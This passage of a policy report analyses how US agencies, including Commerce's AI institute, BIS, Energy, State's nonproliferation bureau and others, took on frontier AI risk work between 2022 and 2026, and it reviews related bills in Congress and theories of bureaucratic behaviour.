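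In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and a year before Biden's order. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. Gladstone's briefings had come before the call for bids, so the bureau was partly responding to a company that stood to gain from the bureau's interest.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, spent 13 months on the work and consulted more than 200 people, including officials in three countries, security experts, and staff at AI companies. They concentrated on two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it. They recommended that the government:

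- impose temporary safeguards on advanced AI, and set up an observatory to follow its development
- train officials and plan for emergencies
- pay for research on making advanced AI safe
- create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to make rules and license AI development, along with civil and criminal liability for harm
- seek international agreements and an international agency to monitor them

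Gladstone's proposed limits on computing power went furthest. Gladstone wanted Congress to outlaw training above a level set by the new regulator, perhaps just above what companies had used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Developers would need permission to train models above a second, lower threshold. Commerce's later threshold would only have made companies report large models. Gladstone also wanted the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

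To explain how strict the rules should be, the authors used an "AI breakout timeline", meaning the time someone would need to match the best existing models from scratch. Their example aimed for 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4. In simplified form:

Training time = operations needed / operations the computers perform per second

Suppose a model needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. For training to take at least eighteen months, or about 47 million seconds, the rules would have to keep an unlicensed developer below about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If each chip runs at 40 percent of its top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that allows about 1,060 chips. But if researchers halved the computation needed, the same chips could train the model in nine months. To address this, the paper suggested that the regulator consider blocking the publication of research that makes training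 more efficient, but conceded that this might harm American industry and prove unworkable.

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without an outside shock. He also thought a ban on releasing open models might push their developers to Europe.

### Doubts about the evidence

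Gladstone had asked experts at leading AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Egan reports in *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* that their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. No such incident happened that year, but this doesn't prove the experts wrong, since even the highest estimate left an 80 percent chance that none would. The bigger problem is that Gladstone collected the estimates informally and in private from people it had chosen, and it acknowledged that the estimates were probably biased.

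Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, endorsed a social media post that appeared to criticise the survey as unscientific, according to VentureBeat. Other critics pointed to the authors' views and connections. The third author, Mark Beall, had left Gladstone to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the study came out. Jeremie Harris said the group was independent of Gladstone and that the company had taken no outside funding for the work.

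David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" in the study but also "a lot of real-world threats" (Krietzberg, 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). That seems fair. Anonymous interviews are useful for learning what worries employees who can't speak publicly, but they are a poor way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and a weak basis for banning a whole category of research.

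### What the department said and did

The study's first page states that it does not reflect the department's views. In March 2024, the department didn't answer TIME's questions, including one about whether the bureau had decided to monitor AI. An official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the study but repeated that it didn't represent the government's position. In June, the department told The Washington Times (2024) that the study was "just one of many sources" it might consult. The department also noted that experts disagreed about the danger and promised to keep working with other agencies.

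Such disclaimers are normal for outside research. But the department's own International Security Advisory Board had also issued a milder warning. Its 68-page assessment, published in November 2023, found that AI would probably make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023).

The bureau's next steps were closely related to that subject. In the spring of 2024 it offered $2 million to help AI developers protect their systems from theft and leaks that could assist weapons programmes. The State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* required a trial of the new protections at a foreign company. The money was for foreign assistance, so it was poorly suited to a problem found mostly at American companies.

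Later that year the bureau offered another $4 million for work on AI models that design molecules. Researchers had shown that software for finding medicines could also find chemicals as potent as nerve agents. In the State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, the bureau asked applicants to assess such models and develop safeguards. These are specialised scientific tools, so most of this work was not about frontier AI. The winners of the two competitions have not been publicly confirmed.

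In July 2025 the State Department merged the bureau with its arms control counterpart. The Arms Control Association reports in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* that current and former officials had expected the merger to weaken the government's work on both arms control and nonproliferation. The weapons work continued, and in the summer of 2026 the merged bureau held another $4 million competition under the same title. This time the department wanted safeguards that would work on open-weight models without much reducing their other abilities, and it dropped an instruction to build on the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

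A new Bureau of Emerging Threats took over the State Department's lead on AI dangers to national security. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for both bureaus, told senators that the department previously "did not anticipate or respond to" adversaries' use of new technology as a weapon (DiNanno 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). He overlooked the 2022 tender and both 2024 competitions. The new bureau's AI work is mainly about foreign adversaries, and his testimony doesn't mention models escaping human control.

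### Does paying for a study count as a claim?

The tender meets part of the definition of a claim, because the bureau acted before anyone told it to. It acted earlier than any other agency covered here, and the study it bought addressed loss of control as well as weapons. But the bureau was asking whether to take responsibility rather than seeking it. The contract was worth one-fortieth of the maximum Congress allowed for setting up the AI Safety Institute. The bureau's published plans for its 2025 budget focused on protecting semiconductor technology and included no visible request for staff to assess frontier models.

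The study is therefore best counted as a tentative step towards claiming responsibility, and the department did not follow it up. The bureau's later competitions are stronger evidence of what it wanted. In 2024 it offered 24 times as much money as it had paid Gladstone, all for work connected to weapons of mass destruction. None of the competitions sought research on loss of control, and there is no public sign that the department asked Congress for the regulator its contractors had proposed.

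## Which explanations fit the seven cases

The table below applies the five measures to each agency's work on frontier risk between 2023 and 2025. It leaves out work on narrower harms, so an agency that was busy throughout the period can still have "none" in every column. The State Department's nonproliferation bureau has its own row because it behaved very differently from the four enforcement bodies in the same case.

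| Agency | Named the risk | Acted before assignment | Sought money or authority | Obtained money or authority | Did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute (Commerce) | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Strong |
| Export-control bureau, BIS (Commerce) | Some | Some | Strong | Little | Little |
| Homeland Security | Some | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Energy | Some | Little | Some | Some | Strong |
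| CDAO (Defense) | None | None | None | None | None |
| NSA (Defense) | Some | Some | Unknown | Some | Some |
| Consumer and civil rights enforcers | None | None | None | None | None |
| Nonproliferation bureau (State) | Some | Strong | Little | None | Little |

A reader could reasonably dispute several of these ratings:

- The Institute gets "strong" for acting first, although Biden signed EO 14110 days before its launch, because the order asked NIST for guidance and the Institute went on to test models.
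- BIS gets "some" for acting first because Biden ordered the reporting rule but not the controls on exporting model weights.
- BIS gets "little" for its work because it sent one survey and neither of its rules lasted.
- Homeland Security gets "some" for its work because its staff helped to test o1, as well as writing reports.
- Energy gets only "some" for what it sought, despite asking for $455 million, because most of that money was for science.
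- CDAO gets "none" for what it obtained because its $100 million for pilot projects was for using frontier models.
- The NSA gets "some" for acting first because its AI Security Center predates Biden's order but mainly protected AI from attackers.
- State's bureau gets "some" for naming the risk because its contractors wrote about loss of human control and the department then distanced itself from what they wrote.

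Two ratings would be higher for 2026. Trump gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models needed early government attention, and Lutnick used the export-control bureau's licensing powers against two of Anthropic's models.

### Budgets, bureau-shaping and autonomy

The Department of Energy behaved most like Niskanen's budget-seeking bureau. Its laboratories got much the same AI programme adopted under two presidents. But the theory is much better at explaining why the department wanted to build AI than why a small part of it tested Claude for nuclear dangers.

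State's nonproliferation bureau is the hardest case for Niskanen's theory to explain. The bureau had paid for a study that warned of catastrophe, but it made no visible request for staff who would act on its findings. A good defense of the theory is that the study proposed a separate new regulator, so promoting the study would have helped fund another agency. But the bureau could still have asked for a small monitoring team of its own.

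Dunleavy's argument that senior officials prefer advising to running things fits Homeland Security. Its weapons office made recommendations without any visible request for legal powers, and Mayorkas hoped that voluntary guidelines would prevent regulation.

BIS did nearly the opposite. It planned to collect quarterly reports from AI developers, the kind of routine work Dunleavy expected senior officials to give away. A supporter of his model could answer that a handful of experts could have run the rule, since it would have covered at most 15 companies, and that Biden had ordered the reporting anyway. But the second answer weakens the model, because officials' preferences don't explain very much if a president's order settles what their bureau does.

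Wilson's account best fits the consumer and civil rights enforcers. They moved early to keep AI inside jurisdictions they already held, and they avoided a new task far from their mission. But the law may explain their restraint more simply. Lawfare's survey of what agencies can do about AI begins with "organic statutes", the laws in which Congress sets out each agency's jurisdiction. For three of the four enforcers, those laws barely covered frontier risk.

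NIST is the strongest case against Wilson's prediction. Its director, Laurie Locascio, publicly welcomed a job that had little to do with much of NIST's older work, that other agencies would share and that soon attracted political opponents. In Wilson's defense, Locascio was a presidential appointee whose superiors had already announced the job, and the career staff reportedly objected. His advice to avoid such jobs has also held up better than his prediction that agencies would avoid them, since by late 2026 the body had lost much of its autonomy to the White House.

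Wilson distrusted joint ventures, but *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, which offers a general theory of how executive agencies cooperate, argues that they form coalitions to protect their autonomy. Because a coalition takes effort, it can persuade politicians that a policy is sound. The enforcers' joint statement of April 2023 took very little effort, so it would have done little to persuade them. The 2024 agreement between Energy and Commerce fits the theory better, because Commerce gave up testing AI models for nuclear risks and Energy let Commerce lead the negotiations with companies.

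### Reputation and older missions

Carpenter's account best fits the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. The agency's access to weapons secrets gave it an ability no rival could match, so it could take on the testing of Claude with little fear of being outdone.

Reputation explains silence less well. Between 2023 and 2024, Homeland Security lost its leading role in assessing CBRN misuse to Energy and the Institute. Maor's account predicts that an agency will speak up when this happens, but there is no public sign that Homeland Security's weapons office did.

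The best defence of the reputation theory is that the office had a record of management problems and more to lose from failing in public than from giving up the work. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because reputation can then explain both a claim and the lack of one. Testing it would require deciding in advance how weak an agency's record must be for the theory to predict no claim.

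Halperin's theory fits CDAO best. The office's instructions to spread the use of AI predate ChatGPT. It followed them under both Biden and Trump, and left the dangers of public models to others.

Halperin's explanation is harder to apply to the State Department's bureau, which worked on weapons but paid for a study that gave as much weight to people losing control of AI as to weapons. His supporters can point out that the bureau studied this unfamiliar problem once, then offered far more money for keeping AI out of weapons programmes.

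### Did politicians decide?

The export-control bureau's record fits Moe's view that politicians assign agencies their roles. The bureau's work on mandatory reporting began with Biden's order and stopped after he left office. In 2026, a new commerce secretary used the bureau's powers in a way that no published rule had described.

Moe's theory explains the Institute less well, because the Institute kept testing models after a hostile administration arrived. That administration disliked the phrase "AI safety" and could easily have closed the small office it inherited, which had few powerful supporters. Moe's defenders can point to Raimondo's hiring of a specialist who didn't have to leave with the president. But civil service status would not have saved the whole office if Lutnick had wanted it gone. It probably survived because he had a use for its staff in evaluating Chinese models.

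No explanation is clearly the best, partly because most can account for even the cases that seem to fit them worst. Comparing cases that have some factor in common is more useful than asking how well each explanation fits each agency.

### Offices under the same secretary

NIST and BIS answered to the same commerce secretary and the same presidents, but they treated AI developers differently. NIST tested models with their developers' consent, while BIS tried to make developers report and then restricted who could use their models. Changes of president can't explain that difference, but the offices' older work can, since NIST's was measurement and BIS's was issuing licences.

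The difference also affected who had influence in June 2026, when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. Transformer, citing Politico, lists Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, among the officials who took part in the White House discussions. Other accounts of those days don't mention him. His presence makes it more likely that the bureau played an active part, though it doesn't mean that he pressed for the order.

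CAISI understood the models but had no power to restrict them. BIS had that power, but it told Congress that CAISI handled the analysis. When Rep. Lieu introduced a bill to require a shutdown mechanism for AI systems, he wrote that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" because of the models' hacking abilities.

The Defense Department offers a better comparison, because both of its offices acted before Biden's order. Hicks and Nakasone worked under the same defence secretary and were responding to the same technology. CDAO set out to use generative AI, while the NSA set out to protect AI from spies and saboteurs. The president had not yet given either office a task, so the obvious explanation is that each followed its existing mission.

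Homeland Security's weapons office and its AI board make a weaker comparison. The office recommended that outside experts evaluate models before release. The board, which included the heads of several AI companies, asked developers to take voluntary steps to protect infrastructure. Biden had asked the office about weapons and the board about infrastructure, so their recommendations would probably have differed whoever their members were.

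### The same agencies under two presidents

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes Trump's AI policy as a sharp departure from Biden's. If agencies simply followed the White House, all of them should have changed course in 2025.

BIS stopped working on the reporting rule, Homeland Security closed its board, and the FTC reversed its order against Rytr. But CDAO kept buying frontier models, the Institute kept testing, and in August 2025, seven months into Trump's term, the NNSA and Anthropic announced their filter for conversations about nuclear weapons.

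Most of the work that stopped was work that new appointees could end with a signature. The testing needed existing staff and willing companies, so it could continue until someone made the effort to stop it. This is some evidence for theories that explain agencies' actions by what their staff want and can do.

It is only a modest one, because Lutnick rewrote the Institute's tasks and the NNSA still had to follow a presidential instruction, NSM-25, which stayed in force until June 2026. The new administration's indifference may have protected some of this work as much as the agencies' determination did.

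### Who moved before Biden's order

An agency can't have been obeying an order that did not exist. The main moves before and just after EO 14110 were these:

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | State's bureau invites bids for a study of AI risk |
| April 2023 | Four enforcement heads announce that existing law covers AI |
| August 2023 | Hicks creates Task Force Lima |
| September 2023 | Nakasone announces the NSA's centre |
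| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs EO 14110 |
| Early November 2023 | Harris and Raimondo unveil the Institute |

Four agencies or groups acted before the order, but none asked for the job of judging how dangerous frontier models were. State's bureau came closest, by paying for advice on whether it should. In June, Axios (2023) found a similar pattern at other agencies. The Federal Communications Commission and the Education Department had commented on AI within their own areas, and another Commerce office, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had just finished collecting opinions on possible rules.

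Officials had noticed the danger. Sen. Reed (2024) and three other senators cited warnings from the Defense, State and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and CISA's director in a letter to Senate leaders. Some of the warnings predate the order. On 7 September 2023, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory told a Senate committee that a small group working in secret might use AI to develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. He added that the country would have to "transform" how it managed such risks. At about the same time, his laboratory was asking for money to build scientific AI.

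The record before ChatGPT is even thinner. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked how agencies had carried out earlier instructions on AI, including an order Trump signed in 2019 that told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI. The plans, due in May 2021, were to list the laws that let each agency regulate AI, the information it collected from companies, and any rules it was considering.

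By November 2022, only five of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and her colleagues examined had published an AI plan. The Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security had not. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws it could apply to AI, ten barriers to regulating AI and four planned actions. In the seven cases, however, it appears only as the parent of the National Institutes of Health, which lent biologists for the tests of o1.

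These plans were about regulating AI in general, so a blank one doesn't show that an agency was ignoring frontier risk. But Energy and Commerce, which did the most frontier testing in 2024, had described almost no authority over AI two years earlier. This is evidence against the idea that either department had long wanted the role. According to the same study, NIST did publish a plan for technical standards in August 2019, as the order required. NIST was used to writing that kind of document, but Commerce, its parent department, published no plan for regulation.

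### Could weak capacity explain it instead?

Lawrence and colleagues offer an explanation that isn't among the six. They blame a lack of expertise, too few staff, uncommitted leaders and vague instructions, so an agency that does little may want the job but be unable to do it. They could confirm that agencies had met only some of the 45 requirements they studied, fewer than 40 percent, though agencies may have met others out of public view.

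Bednar (2025) doesn't discuss AI, but he argues more generally that a lack of capacity keeps presidents from carrying out their policies. He bases this conclusion on a survey of officials, more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings. If he's right, the politicians Moe describes can assign a task without getting the work done.

Capacity helps to explain why sector agencies sent Homeland Security incomplete risk assessments, and how Energy, which already had weapons experts and secure computers, could start testing Claude so soon after Biden's order. But capacity can't explain CDAO's behavior, since CDAO had $100 million for pilots and access to the best commercial models. It also doesn't easily explain the Institute's behavior, since the Institute began with almost no staff and acquired the expertise because Raimondo wanted it.

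Scholars don't yet seem to have tested the six explanations against agencies' roles in frontier AI. *Mapping the Rise of Bureaucratic AI Governance*, a conference paper from April 2026, comes fairly close. It uses text analysis to study how ideology, authority and capacity shape federal rulemaking on AI. But rulemaking is only a small part of this report's subject, since BIS was the only one of these agencies to write rules for frontier models. Most of the others worked through tests, guidance, contracts and voluntary agreements.

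### Who Congress thought was fit for the job

Members of Congress had to consider which agency could do the job, so their proposals are a useful check on the agencies' own claims. The 2024 letter from Reed, Mitt Romney, Jerry Moran and Angus King came with a plan for overseeing the most advanced models. The plan covered four "extreme risks" (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons) but not loss of control.

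Under the plan, developers would notify an overseer before using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model or one meant for work in one of the four dangerous fields. They would need a licence to release the model. The licence for a low-risk model might allow anyone to download it, while the licence for a riskier one might restrict it to customers the developer had vetted. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to report big purchases and check who their customers were.

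The senators compared four possible overseers:

| Possible home | Their reason |
|---|---|
| A committee of several agencies | It could draw on each agency's experts, like the committee that reviews foreign investment |
| Commerce | It could use both NIST and BIS |
| Energy | It had supercomputers, the national laboratories and experience with secrets |
| A new agency | The risks did not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction |

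The senators left Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the NSA off their list, although their letter quotes warnings from the first two. At the time, Homeland Security had more of the main security tasks in Biden's order than any other department. The senators evidently didn't think that having many assignments or issuing a public warning proved an agency could oversee AI companies.

By December 2024 the senators had chosen the Commerce Department. Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* announced a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there. The U.S. Senate (2024) sent the bill to its Commerce committee on 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended. The Institute had published its tests of Claude and o1 over the previous month, which probably helped the case for Commerce, but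 the senators may have decided earlier.

Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy in 2025, but the three main proposals of late 2026, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares, went back to the Department of Commerce. Each would put a new regulator there, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

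| Bill | Who would check the models | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers would have reported serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to Capitol Releases. An under secretary would rank alongside the heads of NIST and BIS, so Trahan was choosing Commerce to run the system, but neither of those existing offices.

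Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to a conventional licensing law. Hashim and his colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls that practice a "de facto" licensing system. The government had not published the framework behind it when Conner wrote in October.

The SAFE AI Act would give Commerce the most to do. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, wanted "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The sponsors' draft text, released on 2 December, would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI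 research. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their own successors, according to Rep. Whitesides. Lutnick had left autonomous behaviour off CAISI's list of tasks in 2025, and some members of Congress were now trying to give CAISI related work.

Committee politics may partly explain the choice of Commerce. Joe Manchin, who chaired the committee that oversees Energy, wrote a bill that gave the risk work to Energy. But the Senate sent Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to its Commerce committee even though they had chosen Energy, so a bill's choice of agency doesn't determine which committee gets it. A simpler explanation is that Commerce had CAISI, which had several years of experience and agreements with the leading developers. If so, Raimondo's claim in 2023 was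 still shaping what Congress proposed three years later, under a president from the other party.

One good objection to the choice is that NIST builds consensus standards and isn't a regulator, as Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. Baird had been Raimondo's senior counsellor for technology, so she was an unlikely critic of Commerce. She wanted safety reviews to begin at once while a commission spent six months on questions including what the government's role should be.

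IAPS's *AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents* searches all federal agencies for useful examples, using measures that include technical expertise, enforcement against powerful companies and experience with uncertain risks. It highlights the Environmental Protection Agency, financial regulators, the office that licenses commercial space flight, and regulatory work within the Departments of Energy and Defense. IAPS suggests these for further study and doesn't rank them or recommend any for AI. Still, they show how different NIST is from an ordinary regulator. All three of the 2026 bills would have to create a regulator within Commerce, a role the Institute has never had.

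### How much can seven cases show?

There are six explanations, seven cases and a great deal of freedom in how to match them. The neatest matches are the NSA with cyberattacks and Energy with nuclear weapons. NSM-25 divided frontier risk into four kinds. If each agency had received one of the four at random, both would have ended up with their speciality only 1 time in 16:

(1/4) × (1/4) = 1/16

That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but nobody had proposed luck. To compare two serious explanations, one needs to ask how strongly each predicted the result:

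Support for A over B = probability of the result if A is true / probability of the result if B is true

Halperin would have expected the NSA to want the cyber work, but a White House official who gave each task to the best-qualified agency would have divided the work the same way. If both explanations make this division equally likely, it doesn't help us choose between them. The case of the two Defense offices in 2023 is more informative because the White House hadn't yet assigned any tasks.

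Motives are harder to establish than results because agencies wrote their public statements for Congress, companies and the press. An agency could have privately asked for a bigger role and been refused, or fought to avoid one. Political appointees ran most of these agencies, so an agency's wishes are often hard to separate from the president's. The seven agencies also influenced each other, and the Institute's growth probably made it easier for others to stay out.

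A few findings don't depend on knowing anyone's motives. No agency publicly sought the job of judging frontier models before Biden's order, and an agency that badly wanted it would probably have left some trace. In the known budgets, the large sums were for using or building AI. Energy's request for 2025 was 45 times the most that Congress allowed for setting up the Institute, and CDAO's pilots were also much better funded. So the pursuit of money explains little about which agencies took on frontier risk.

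The explanation that agencies took on the parts of frontier risk related to their older work also fits the cases, at least as a description. The cases don't establish how much of this was the agencies' choice. Loss of control matched no agency's older work. Biden assigned it only to the Institute, where a political appointee had hired the specialist who could work on it, and in the public record no other agency asked to share it.
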